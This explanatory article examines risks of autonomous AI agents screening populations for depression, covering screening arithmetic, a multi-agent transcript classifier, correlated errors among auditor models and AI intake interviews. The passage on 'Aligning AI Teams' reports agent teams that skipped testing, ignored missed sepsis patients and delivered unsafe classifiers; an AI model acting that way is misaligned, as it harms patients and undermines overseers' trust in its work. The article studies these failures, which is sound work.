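# Mass Psychological Screening by Autonomous AI Agents: Risks and Evidence

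## What mass psychological screening is and what AI agents change

Mass psychological screening means testing large numbers of people who have not sought help, to find those who may have a mental disorder or may harm themselves or others. Schools, armies, clinics and employers have done this for decades with questionnaires and short interviews, but the supply of staff limited how many people a programme could reach. An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools towards a goal, with little or no human direction between steps. Agents loosen the staffing limit because they can read a record, hold an interview, score the answers and draft a referral. No country appears to run a fully autonomous screening programme, though many of the parts exist.

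### Screening, diagnosis and surveillance

Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), written for the World Health Organization (WHO), is the standard account of screening. It defines screening as the "presumptive identification of unrecognized disease or defect" by tests that staff can apply quickly. The identification is presumptive because the test only separates people who probably have a condition from people who probably do not. A positive result is a flag, a mark of possible risk, and a physician must then examine the person to find out whether they have the condition.

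WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for European policy-makers, also separates screening from early diagnosis, which concerns people who already have symptoms. Depression does not fit this division well, because a depressed person has symptoms by definition. *Depression screening and mental health outcomes in children and adolescents* explains that a depression programme is meant to find people who are depressed now, have not sought treatment, and whose doctors have not recognised their depression. It can help only if it improves on what ordinary care would have done for them, so flagging someone already in treatment adds nothing.

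A screening programme tests a person at a set moment, ideally after explaining the test, and reports the result back. Surveillance is continuous, often happens without the person's knowledge, and leaves the result with whoever is watching. Language models make this distinction harder to maintain. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that assess people by talking with them, models that combine language with voice, face or bodily signals, and models that passively read diaries or social media posts. Passive reading requires no invitation or answers, so an operator could run it on a whole population without anyone knowing they had been tested.

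### From invitation to follow-up

A test is one part of a screening programme. In the pathway that WHO sets out, the organisers first identify who is eligible and invite them, with enough information to make a real choice. After people take the test, the programme refers those who test positive and tells the others that their result was negative. Clinicians then confirm the true cases and rule out the rest, treat those who need it and follow them up. The organisers then collect outcomes, including the cases that the test missed. The programme will not work if any of these steps is missing, however good the test is.

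For depression, the test is usually a questionnaire with a threshold, the score above which a person is flagged. *Screening for depression in children and adolescents*, the plan for a review of the evidence, does not count handing out a questionnaire as screening unless the threshold is fixed in advance.

The PHQ-9, the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, is the questionnaire that appears most often in the research. Its questions cover the nine diagnostic criteria for major depression, and *Depression and Cardiac Disease* notes that the first two, on low mood and loss of pleasure, also serve as a shorter test, the PHQ-2. People rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 to 3. Total scores range from 0 to 27, and a common threshold is 10. The PHQ-8 omits the ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm, and has a maximum score of 24.

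Developers often train or test AI systems against PHQ-8 scores, which contain no direct information about suicidal thoughts. The scores are also screening results, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would match the results of a questionnaire, which is a weaker achievement than matching the judgment of a psychiatrist who had examined the person.

### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test leaves unflagged. Neither tells a flagged person what they most want to know, which is how likely they are to have the condition. That figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the screened population that has the condition:

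PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

The top of the fraction is the true flags. The bottom is all flags, true and false.

*Detecting Depression in Patients with Coronary Heart Disease* reports that 4 to 7 percent of people in the community have depression in a given year. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom are depressed, using a hypothetical test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity.

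| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 40 out of 135, or about 30 percent, so about seven in ten flags are wrong even though the test seems reasonably accurate. Screening a million people would produce 95,000 wrong flags. If only 5 people in 1,000 had the condition, the same test would have a PPV of about 4 percent. Low PPV is the basic difficulty with screening for rare events such as suicide.

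Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 90 percent and reduced specificity to 80 percent. The programme would find five more depressed people but wrongly flag 95 more people, and the PPV would fall to 19 percent.

WHO lists the harms these errors can cause. A false flag can bring anxiety, sadness and poor sleep that for some people last three years or longer, and the follow-up examinations can lengthen the wait for patients who came with symptoms. A false all-clear may lead someone to ignore symptoms that deserve attention. Even a correct flag can do harm through overdiagnosis, which means finding a real condition that would never have harmed the person. By British estimates, breast cancer screening saves 4 lives and finds 13 cancers that would have done no harm for every 1,000 women aged 50 to 70 invited every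 three years. In mental health, an example of overdiagnosis would be flagging a depressive episode that was about to lift by itself.

### When a programme is worth running

Wilson and Jungner offered ten principles for deciding whether to screen at all. WHO's *Screening. When is it appropriate and how can we get it right?* (2020) still treats them as the gold standard. In brief:

1. The condition is an important health problem.
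2. An accepted treatment exists.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The condition has a recognisable latent or early stage.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The population finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the condition develops.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding cases, including diagnosis and treatment, is in proportion to medical spending as a whole.
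10. Case-finding continues over time and is not a single campaign.

An AI agent most directly affects the fifth and ninth principles, which cover the test and its cost. It does not by itself help meet the third, which requires follow-up care. Schielen (2025), in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, traced many of the principles to earlier American work, including ten criteria from a 1951 conference. Those criteria also included follow-up care, but they allowed screening where facilities were lacking if the community might be willing to meet the needs it revealed. Wilson and Jungner's version has no such allowance, so anyone who wants to screen a population with few clinicians is in effect arguing for the 1951 view.

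Schielen also cites a 1957 remark that when tests select people for jobs or the armed forces, false negatives are very harmful but false positives may not be. That judgement takes the institution's point of view. An applicant kept out of a job by a false positive would weigh the harms differently, and the same applies to any programme that serves someone other than the person it tests.

### What makes a system an agent

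An AI agent receives a goal and works out how to reach it, whereas an ordinary chatbot responds to messages. *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan, 2024) describes how an agent would do this in a clinical setting: it breaks the goal into subtasks, ranks them, works through them, checks at each step whether it has succeeded, and records what it changed. One of the paper's sample goals is to determine how severe each patient's depression is on a waiting list, using medical records, rating scales and biometric data. Developers often use one agent to coordinate several others, or place agents at the stages of a pipeline, a fixed series of processing steps.

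Such systems vary in how much they may do alone. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, adapt the stages of autonomy used for self-driving cars to psychotherapy. Assistive systems do small jobs such as collecting intake information, collaborative systems draft material for a therapist to review, and fully autonomous systems assess and treat without direct oversight. Grabb and colleagues grade autonomy across triage, diagnosis, treatment, monitoring and documentation. Schuster (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, ranks systems by what they can do.

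| Scheme | Levels, lowest to highest | Human role at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Stade and colleagues | Assistive, collaborative, fully autonomous | No direct oversight |
| Grabb and colleagues | Low to high | Approves few actions |
| Schuster | Knowledge, elementary, integration, saturation, mastery | In theory, none |

All three schemes focus mainly on treatment, and they can make autonomous screening seem further off than it is. Schuster calls the fifth level "purely hypothetical with current technology", but puts conducting clinical interviews and applying clinical tests at the second level and early risk-flagging at the third. In the same article, Schuster notes that a fairly simple system can deal with patients almost on its own, and expects autonomy to arrive sooner in narrow applications. Screening is one such application, so an operator could remove the staff from it long before anyone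 builds an autonomous therapist.

Stade and colleagues' example of assessment at the fully autonomous stage, the top of their scale, is automated symptom-checking that runs unobtrusively in the background. This may be convenient in a treatment the patient has chosen, but it would be surveillance if applied across a population.

### Four tasks to automate

An autonomous programme would hand over four tasks, and the risks of each are different.

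Screening programs normally test everyone in a group set by policy, such as a school year or all new recruits. An agent could instead search records or messages for people who seem worth testing. That search is itself a test with its own false positives, and people it wrongly passes over may never be counted as missed cases.

Testing means asking the questions. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) describes a research competition entry in which one agent interviewed simulated people while a second re-estimated 21 depression symptoms after every turn. Scores varied from run to run, so the team interviewed each simulated person 30 times and submitted the three runs closest to the median. A real screening programme would probably interview each person only once.

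Judging means turning answers into a score and a flag. Some systems do only this. *HiMA-MDD* (2026), for example, starts from a finished interview and uses the PHQ-8's structure to control which evidence each specialist agent sees and which item scores it may propose.

A screening mistake affects the person when an agent acts on the result. Grabb and colleagues ask what an agent should do on finding someone actively suicidal. It could try to dissuade the person, or it could call an ambulance to their home, message their emergency contacts and prepare the papers for involuntary commitment, which is detention for psychiatric examination or treatment without the person's agreement. With human review, in which someone examines each flag before anything happens, a wrong score might take up a few minutes of a clinician's time, but without review it could put a healthy person in a locked ward.

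### The case for screening everyone

Supporters first point to the size of the need. WHO estimates that more than a billion people live with a mental disorder, and most do not get adequate care. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* reports that even a rich country like the United States meets only 27.2 percent of its estimated mental health needs, and more than half of its counties have no psychiatric services. Grabb and colleagues report that fewer than a fifth of psychiatrists see new patients and that the average wait for a first in-person appointment can exceed two months. Training more psychiatrists will take years.

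Many people never join a waiting list for care because nobody has noticed that they are ill. *Depression and Cardiac Disease* cites a study of heart attack patients in which the treating teams recognised depression in fewer than 15 percent of the patients who had it. The argument for screening everyone is that if doctors miss depression in patients already under medical care, a system that waits for people to ask for help will miss far more of it elsewhere. Having clinicians interview everyone is unaffordable, but each further interview by an agent uses only some computing and none of a clinician's time.

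Alison Darcy, who founded the chatbot company Woebot Health, adds in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume that critics should compare AI with the care people actually get, which has biases and gaps of its own. In her company's early data from a New Jersey health provider, patients were about four times as likely to follow up with the chatbot as to complete an ordinary referral. These figures come from a vendor and concern people who had already been referred. They are still relevant to screening, because many people it flags never reach care.

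The case for screening by AI agents is strong on need but weaker on what happens after someone is flagged. The test is cheap, but in the example above, 135 people in every 1,000 would then need a proper examination, and a county without a psychiatrist has nobody to do it. The organisers could leave the flags unconfirmed or let the agent go on to diagnose and treat people. Grabb and colleagues sketch the second option, in which AI manages mild depression, including medication, while moderate and severe cases still get in-person care. The shortage of clinicians that justifies automated testing therefore also pushes automation into diagnosis and treatment, where errors do more harm. The Academy's volume cites a review that warns of a two-tier system in which disadvantaged groups get only the AI.

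Fully autonomous screening at population scale is still a proposal. Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) come closest to a full design in *An Agentic LLM-Based Framework for Population-Scale Mental Health Screening*. They tested it on 189 recorded interviews and write that it "could be scaled" to millions of clinical interactions. Grabb and colleagues state explicitly that they are describing highly autonomous care, not endorsing it. Li and colleagues conclude that language models cannot yet replace validated tests or clinical judgment where the stakes are high.

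The evidence therefore has to come from related cases. Research systems give some idea of how well agents question and judge people. Hospitals, schools and chatbot companies already run software that flags real people, and randomised trials have measured whether screening leaves people better off. Older mass programmes used no AI, but they tested whole populations, and their records show what armies, employers and governments did with the results.

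## A multi-agent system that reads interview transcripts for depression

The pipeline that Lorenzoni and colleagues published in May 2026 automates the judging task. It takes the transcript of a finished interview and returns a single digit that marks the speaker as depressed or not depressed. The test was small, but we can use its figures to estimate what would happen if an operator ran such a system on a million people.

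### How the pipeline reaches a verdict

The system compares each new transcript with past interviews whose labels are known. It stores each past interview as an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar texts. It embeds the new transcript and retrieves stored interviews above a similarity cut-off of 0.75, with the five nearest as a fallback. It then combines these examples, their labels, some clinical instructions and the new transcript in a prompt that tells GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to output 0 or 1.

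The cut-off that the paper calls a "threshold" only controls which examples the model sees, and the pipeline has no screening threshold.

Eight agents choose the settings, and an orchestrator coordinates them.

| Agent | What it sets | When it may make a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preprocessing | How to shorten and embed transcripts | Macro-F1 rises by at least 0.02 |
| 2. Similarity | How to measure similarity | Macro-F1 rises by more than 0.01 |
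| 3. Selection | How many examples to retrieve, up to five | Recall is still improving |
| 4. Diversity | Whether to avoid near-identical examples | Examples overlap heavily and recall does not drop |
| 5. Filters | Whether to discard weak examples | Confidence is low and macro-F1 does not drop |
| 6. Data expansion | Whether to enlarge the pool of examples | Macro-F1 drops by no more than 0.02 |
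| 7. Cut-off | The similarity cut-off | Macro-F1 rises by more than 0.01 |
| 8. Final validation | How much randomness the model's answers have | Macro-F1 is at least as high as before |

Macro-F1 is the score that drives most of these rules. For one class of people, say the depressed, F1 combines the true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

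Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for depressed people and for everyone else. Computing it means running the language model on labelled interviews, which costs money, so the agents first check each change with cheaper proxies, such as how similar the retrieved examples are. They run the full test only on promising changes. The orchestrator freezes each setting that passes and rolls the system back if a later change lowers macro-F1 or recall.

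These agents have much less freedom than the word "agent" usually implies. Each one searches a short list of options under a written rule, and none can contact a patient or order an examination. However, no person approves their decisions about how the classifier works, and those decisions affect everyone it assesses.

### The 189 interviews

Lorenzoni and colleagues tested the pipeline on DAIC-WOZ, a set of recorded interviews from the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies (USC ICT). The interviewer is an animated character called Ellie, controlled by a person in another room. USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Database* lists 189 sessions averaging 16 minutes. The pipeline cuts each transcript to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, before embedding it, so it compares interviews using only a short part of each.

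Each participant also filled in the PHQ-8, and the dataset's documentation, USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, bases the depression label on a score of 10 or more. The questionnaire alone would therefore give the label in a few minutes. The conversation is only worth analysing if people won't fill in the form, won't answer it honestly, or don't know anyone is testing them.

Much of the research depends on these recordings. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 129 results on detecting depression from text, 73 of which used DAIC-WOZ or related data sets. Across independent data sets, the pooled accuracy was 0.80 and the pooled recall 0.76, so the pipeline's results are good but not unusual for the field.

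Models can also classify the participants in these recordings from the interviewer's words alone. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained some models only on what participants said and others only on what the interviewer said. On the DAIC-WOZ development set, the best interviewer-only model reached a macro-F1 of 0.88 and the best participant-only model 0.85. The interviewer-only models used a few prompts, such as whether the person still goes to therapy, and how the questioning changed afterwards. If the transcripts that Lorenzoni and colleagues used include Ellie's lines, some of the pipeline's accuracy may come from the reactions of the person controlling Ellie. That accuracy might not carry over to interviews that follow a different script.

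Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, examined 66 papers that used DAIC-WOZ to predict severity scores. Only 30 percent reported results on a held-out test set (interviews not used to build the model), and 82 percent relied on a single run. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) treats DAIC-WOZ as a controlled benchmark and explicitly not as evidence that a system is ready for clinics.

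### A score from about 28 people

Lorenzoni and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.857, a macro-F1 of 0.825 and a recall of 0.875 for the frozen settings. The alternatives that the last two agents rejected had an accuracy of 0.821 at best. These accuracies imply a sample of 28 interviews, since 0.857 is 24 right out of 28, 0.821 is 23 out of 28, and no smaller group produces both. The official validation set has 35 interviews, so seven seem to be missing from the results.

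The paper defines 0 as depressed and 1 as not depressed, then reports a recall of 0.875 for class 1. If those labels are right, 0.875 is the share of people without depression whom the system classified correctly, and the paper gives no figure for sensitivity. The definition is probably a mistake, because the pipeline's rules treat depressed people as the positive class.

A recall of 0.875 suggests that the system found seven of eight depressed people. It would then have wrongly flagged three of the 20 people who were not depressed, for a specificity of 0.85. But those counts give a macro-F1 of 0.836, and the paper reports 0.825. All three figures would fit if the recall were really 0.857, or six out of seven, and two digits were swapped in print. Specificity would then also be 0.857. Since specificity is around 0.85 either way, the calculations below use a recall of 0.875 and a specificity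 of 0.85.

With so few people, neither figure is precise. The 95 percent confidence interval is 47 to nearly 100 percent for seven out of eight, and 62 to 97 percent for 17 out of 20. The scores of the settings that the agents froze and the best ones they rejected in the last two steps differed by a single interview. Lorenzoni and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that running the frozen settings again could produce a lower score and suggesting that future versions use statistical tests before locking any settings.

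Results will probably also be worse in practice because the agents chose their settings on the same validation interviews that supplied the reported scores, which tends to inflate scores. The drop can be large. Watawana and colleagues' best participant-only model fell from 0.85 on the development set to 0.59 on the test set. The sixth agent's rules also allow it to add the official test interviews to the pool of examples, which would leave nothing in the data set for a fair final check.

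### The same error rates in a million people

Suppose the rates hold anyway, and an operator screens a million people, of whom 5 percent are depressed. The system finds 43,750 of the 50,000 depressed people and misses 6,250. It also flags 142,500 people who are not depressed, or 15 percent of the other 950,000.

| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (close to DAIC-WOZ) | 262,500 | 105,000 | 37,500 | 71% |
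| 5% | 43,750 | 142,500 | 6,250 | 23% |
| 0.5% | 4,375 | 149,250 | 625 | 3% |

The benchmark looks so encouraging because depression is common among its participants, as the top row shows. In the version of DAIC-WOZ that *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* used, 55 of 180 participants, or about 31 percent, were depressed. At that rate, seven in ten flags are right, but when the same test is used on a general population, more than three in four are wrong. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* cites a WHO estimate that 3.8 percent of people have depression, and at that rate the PPV would be about 19 percent. The 0.5 percent row applies to rarer events, such as suicide attempts.

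Across the confidence interval for specificity alone, the PPV at 5 percent prevalence could be anywhere from about 11 to 59 percent. Larger bodies of evidence point towards the lower half of that range. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* pooled 105 studies of speech-based detection. Using each study's worst experiment, it found a sensitivity of 63 percent and a specificity of 60 percent, which gives a PPV of 8 percent at the same prevalence. Using each study's best experiment, it found 84 and 83 percent, which gives a PPV of 21 percent.

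A 23 percent PPV alone is not a reason to reject screening. A flagged person would be almost five times as likely to be depressed as someone picked at random, and a clinician could sort the true flags from the false ones. But if each examination took an hour, checking all 186,250 flags would occupy more than 100 full-time clinicians for a year.

### Can a second agent check the first?

Developers could respond by having another agent check every flag before it reaches a person. A second reading would cost little. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* reports spending between $2 and $8 on each simulated person, which covered a whole batch of interviews.

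The check helps more when the two agents make different mistakes. Suppose the second agent has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first and reads only the flagged transcripts. If its errors are independent of the first agent's, it wrongly confirms 15 percent of the false flags, and the PPV rises to 64 percent. But it also rejects some correct flags, so missed cases almost double. If it repeats all of the first agent's errors, the results don't change. The table includes a middle case, in which the second agent repeats half of the errors but is equally accurate overall.

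| Screening a million people at 5% prevalence | True flags | False flags | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 43,750 | 142,500 | 6,250 | 23% |
| Second agent, independent errors | 38,281 | 21,375 | 11,719 | 64% |
| Second agent, repeats half the errors | 40,625 | 71,250 | 9,375 | 36% |
| Second agent, repeats every error | 43,750 | 142,500 | 6,250 | 23% |

The case for using agents to audit other agents depends on their errors being independent, and the evidence on this is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that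 a more accurate auditor may not be a more independent one.

A depression flag is a yes-or-no judgment, so the main question is whether two models misjudge the same people. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this with job applications. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared each rating with a human one. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from quirks in the human ratings, which would make both models look wrong in the same direction, but the errors are still far from independent.

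*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same when it compared language models with models built for grading. The language models repeated nearly all of one grading model's confident errors, and passing cases from one judge to another helped only slightly.

Depression screening shows signs of this as well. The DS@GT team ran two versions of its system with different interviewer models and the same scoring model. One simulated person had a true score of 6 on a 63-point depression scale, which is minimal, but the two versions gave scores of 28 and 20. Both also overestimated the scores of four other simulated people. The team attributes the errors to personas that deflect questions, a problem that changing the interviewer model would not fix. The system came second among 21 teams, yet its best run put only 55 percent of the simulated people in the right severity category.

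Two other 2026 systems include a built-in second check. Ye, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning*, use one agent to extract symptoms, one to look up diagnostic criteria, one to estimate a PHQ-8 score and one to audit the result. On 37 held-out DAIC-WOZ interviews, the average error was 5.24 points without the auditor and 5.02 with it. The auditor most often corrected overestimates, for example where someone had talked a lot about temporary exhaustion, and a screening programme needs this kind of correction. But the improvement is about a fifth of a point on a 24-point scale. Danylenko and Unold built a model with an average error of 5.0 on the official DAIC-WOZ test set and found that it explained less of the variation in scores than guessing the average for everybody. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the audited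 system may still estimate severity poorly.

All four agents in Ye and colleagues' system run on the same model with different prompts. The auditor checks claims against the transcript, so it can catch unsupported ones. It is much less likely to catch mistakes the model tends to make about depression, because it runs on that model too.

*DepressionAgent* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the errors its system corrected and the errors it introduced. The system examines video blogs, using agents that argue for and against depression. When the evidence from text conflicts with the evidence from voice and face, the agents reconsider, which corrected 111 wrong judgments but made 59 right ones wrong. A later step rereads the transcripts of everyone judged low-risk so far, which corrected another 35 judgments and made 10 wrong.

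The rereading step corrected more errors than it introduced partly because more than half of the people in those videos were depressed. The step can only add flags, so the 35 corrections were depressed people the system had missed and the 10 new errors were healthy people. The sample had roughly 485 depressed and 400 healthy cases. At the same rates, in a million people with 5 percent prevalence, the step would find about 3,600 more depressed people and wrongly flag about 24,000 more healthy ones.

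### When nobody is responsible for the whole system

Checks can also fail because each agent keeps to its own job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this with a task similar to screening, in which agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for at least 95 percent sensitivity and an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No classifier could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents, which knew that a missed case would be fatal, had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

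The researchers gave the task either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and ran each setup about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tried, the team's classifier was 59 percentage points less sensitive than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two.

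Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else in the group. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished classifier on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference. In a second task, a news recommender, the gap was only 3 to 17 points and the explanation fitted less well. All the models came from one company. Still, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding. Across 12 tasks, teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents.

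Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Two changes together worked best: putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change any agent's code, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Defenders of agent audits can build on this result, but an auditor needs authority over the whole result and a clear statement of which errors matter most.

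The orchestrator in Lorenzoni and colleagues' pipeline can overrule every other agent, but its instructions are to protect macro-F1 and recall. A system can do well on both while flagging far more healthy people than any health service could examine.

### Who decides how many false flags a missed case is worth

The right balance between false flags and missed cases depends on what follows a flag. A false flag does little harm if it leads to a friendly phone call, but a great deal if it leads to a police visit or a lost job. Macro-F1 weights false flags and missed cases equally, whatever happens to people afterwards.

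It also depends on prevalence, so a setting that wins on the benchmark can lose badly in the population. Take two hypothetical settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Macro-F1 at 30% prevalence | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 at 5% prevalence | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| False flags per million at 5% prevalence | 190,000 | 47,500 |
| Missed cases per million at 5% prevalence | 5,000 | 20,000 |

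An agent that tuned itself on data like DAIC-WOZ would choose setting A, but the same agent would choose setting B if it tuned itself on the general population. Setting A finds 15,000 more depressed people than B but also raises 142,500 more false flags, or 9.5 for each extra case. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens after a flag and how much treatment helps, and the agents have no information about either.

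As safeguards, Lorenzoni and colleagues have the orchestrator undo changes that reduce recall, and they require two of the agents to avoid a "precision collapse", a sharp fall in the share of flags that are correct. But no rule limits the number of false flags. And because the language model returns only a 0 or a 1, a health service that wanted fewer flags would have no threshold to adjust. It would have to rewrite the prompt or change the examples, then measure the effect again.

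One fairly simple remedy is for the people responsible for the programme to set the relative weight of the two errors and the expected prevalence in advance. The agents could then minimise the total weighted error. This would let patients and regulators see a decision that is open to dispute, though it would not make the classifier more accurate.

### One mistake, repeated across a population

Clinicians also make mistakes, probably many, but different clinicians make different ones, so a person whom one doctor misjudges can get a better answer from the next. A single model applied to a whole population misjudges everyone who talks in a particular way, and will probably do so again at the next screening. Zhu and colleagues describe a speaker whose low mood and bad sleep came from upcoming exams. Their system recognised the cause, but a system that didn't could flag a large part of a student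 population in the same week.

Using several models offers limited protection against error because they can make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, explains that independent errors tend to cancel out while correlated ones accumulate, and that switching providers does not restore diversity if all the models share a bias. Kim and colleagues simulated job applicants whose résumés went to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had chosen at random, almost everyone would have got an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got none. Some of them may have been weak candidates, whom accurate models would also agree to reject. Similarly, someone wrongly flagged for depression could consult a second and a third system and get the same answer each time.

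On the other hand, a mistake that one model makes everywhere is easier to find than thousands of scattered human mistakes, and a developer can correct it for everybody at once. This only works if someone examines the people the system flagged and a sample of those it didn't, then reports back on who was depressed.

Lorenzoni and colleagues say their pipeline could run in health records, telemedicine and large screening platforms, but they do not explain how people would consent to having their conversations read, who would examine those it flagged, or what treatment would follow. They also have not tested it in the field. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a speech-based model with data from a large American health company and notes that most earlier studies were small and took place in tightly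 controlled settings. A reasonable next step would be to run the pipeline, without further changes, on a few thousand ordinary patients and have a clinician interview everyone it flags and a random sample of the rest.

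## AI intake interviews and the work of clinicians

The pipeline that Lorenzoni and colleagues built assesses interviews that others have already conducted. Other agents conduct the interview themselves and choose each question based on the last answer. In health services, intake clinicians usually do this work. They ask new patients about their symptoms, check whether they are in danger, and decide how soon they need care and what kind (triage). An agent that did this well would change what clinicians do, and perhaps how many of them a service employs.

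### An agent that holds a psychiatric interview

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes PsyCIDRA, a system that divides the work between two agents. The interviewer talks to the person by text chat, without a fixed list of questions. It keeps a private notepad with the evidence so far, topics covered, unresolved issues, possible explanations and a plan for the next one to three questions. It can also consult the diagnostic requirements in ICD-11, WHO's classification of diseases, and 60 short expert-written guides to particular situations, such as a patient who is reluctant to talk. If the person seems to be in urgent danger, a safety tool stops the interview, shows a fixed message directing them to human help and marks the session for human review.

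The diagnostic agent reads the interview transcript but doesn't talk to anyone. It looks up the disorders that seem plausible and notes which symptoms the person reported, which they denied and which never came up. It then lists up to three possible disorders, or none if the evidence doesn't support any. The report goes to an expert, not to the person interviewed.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared PsyCIDRA with direct prompting, in which the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did the same tasks without PsyCIDRA's tools and detailed guidance. They first tested both on 81 simulated patients they had kept out of the system's development. A language model played each patient from a profile based on real health records. PsyCIDRA's first choice matched the recorded diagnosis in 60.5 percent of cases, compared with 51.9 percent for direct prompting.

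The researchers then randomly assigned adult volunteers in Iran to one interviewer or the other and analysed 101 interviews. Two psychologists read each transcript and decided whether it supported any diagnosis. PsyCIDRA agreed with them on that question in 79.6 percent of its interviews, and direct prompting in 65.4 percent. Either gap could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2 to 19 percentage points for the simulated patients and from −3 to 31 for the volunteers.

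A sharper comparison comes from giving all 101 transcripts to both diagnostic methods.

| Psychologists' view of the transcript | Transcripts | PsyCIDRA's agent named a disorder | Direct prompting named a disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a diagnosis | 43 | 42 | 43 |
| Does not support a diagnosis | 58 | 19 | 31 |
| Of those 58, neither psychologist listed even a possible disorder | 24 | 4 | 6 |

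PsyCIDRA's agent missed almost nobody, but it named a disorder in a third of the interviews where the psychologists did not. Direct prompting did so in more than half. The psychologists also withheld a diagnosis when an interview had not produced enough evidence, so these extra diagnoses are not all false alarms about healthy people. In the 24 clearest cases, PsyCIDRA's agent named a disorder in only four. Still, 13 of its 19 extra diagnoses were adjustment disorder, an excessive reaction to a stressful event. This disorder is hard to distinguish from ordinary distress, which would be very common in a population screen.

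The psychologists could also judge only what the interviewer brought out. If it never asked about drug use, for example, neither they nor the diagnostic agent would detect that anything was missing, and the two could agree on the wrong answer. The interview ratings give some reason to worry about this. PsyCIDRA scored higher than direct prompting on rapport and flow but slightly lower on diagnostic inquiry, at 3.53 against 3.68 out of 5. One psychologist marked it down heavily for failing to rule out physical causes and substance use, while the other saw almost no difference.

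At least one of the two psychologists had concerns about how PsyCIDRA handled a crisis in two of its 49 interviews, and neither had such concerns about the 52 direct-prompting interviews. Those numbers are too small to show that PsyCIDRA is less safe. The study's records show when the safety tool flagged an interview for human review, but not whether anyone then contacted the person. Of 80 volunteers who answered questions about both comfort and distress, 15 agreed that the conversation had made them more distressed.

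An interview and report cost about $0.16 in model fees, so a million of them would cost about $160,000, plus hosting and the wages of the experts who read the reports. Those wages would make up almost the whole cost of the programme.

Mohammadi and colleagues also describe two comparable systems. MAGI uses several agents to work through the MINI, a standard psychiatric interview with branching questions, and may rephrase or clarify the questions. Its developers tested it on depression, two anxiety disorders and suicide risk against psychologists' judgments. TalkToAlba begins with open questions and then checks the criteria in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. Its developers tested it for nine disorders on 303 people, comparing its results with diagnoses that participants said they had already received from clinicians. That test cannot show whether TalkToAlba finds people whose illness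 no clinician has diagnosed.

### Chatbots at the entrance to England's talking therapies

Health services already use simpler systems for intake. People in England can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the public service for anxiety and depression, and many do so through Limbic Access, a chatbot on the service's website. The chatbot checks their eligibility, takes their details, asks about their symptoms and gives them questionnaires including the PHQ-9. A clinician then receives the answers and carries out the assessment. These people have come for help, so this is not screening, but a screening programme would need the same steps.

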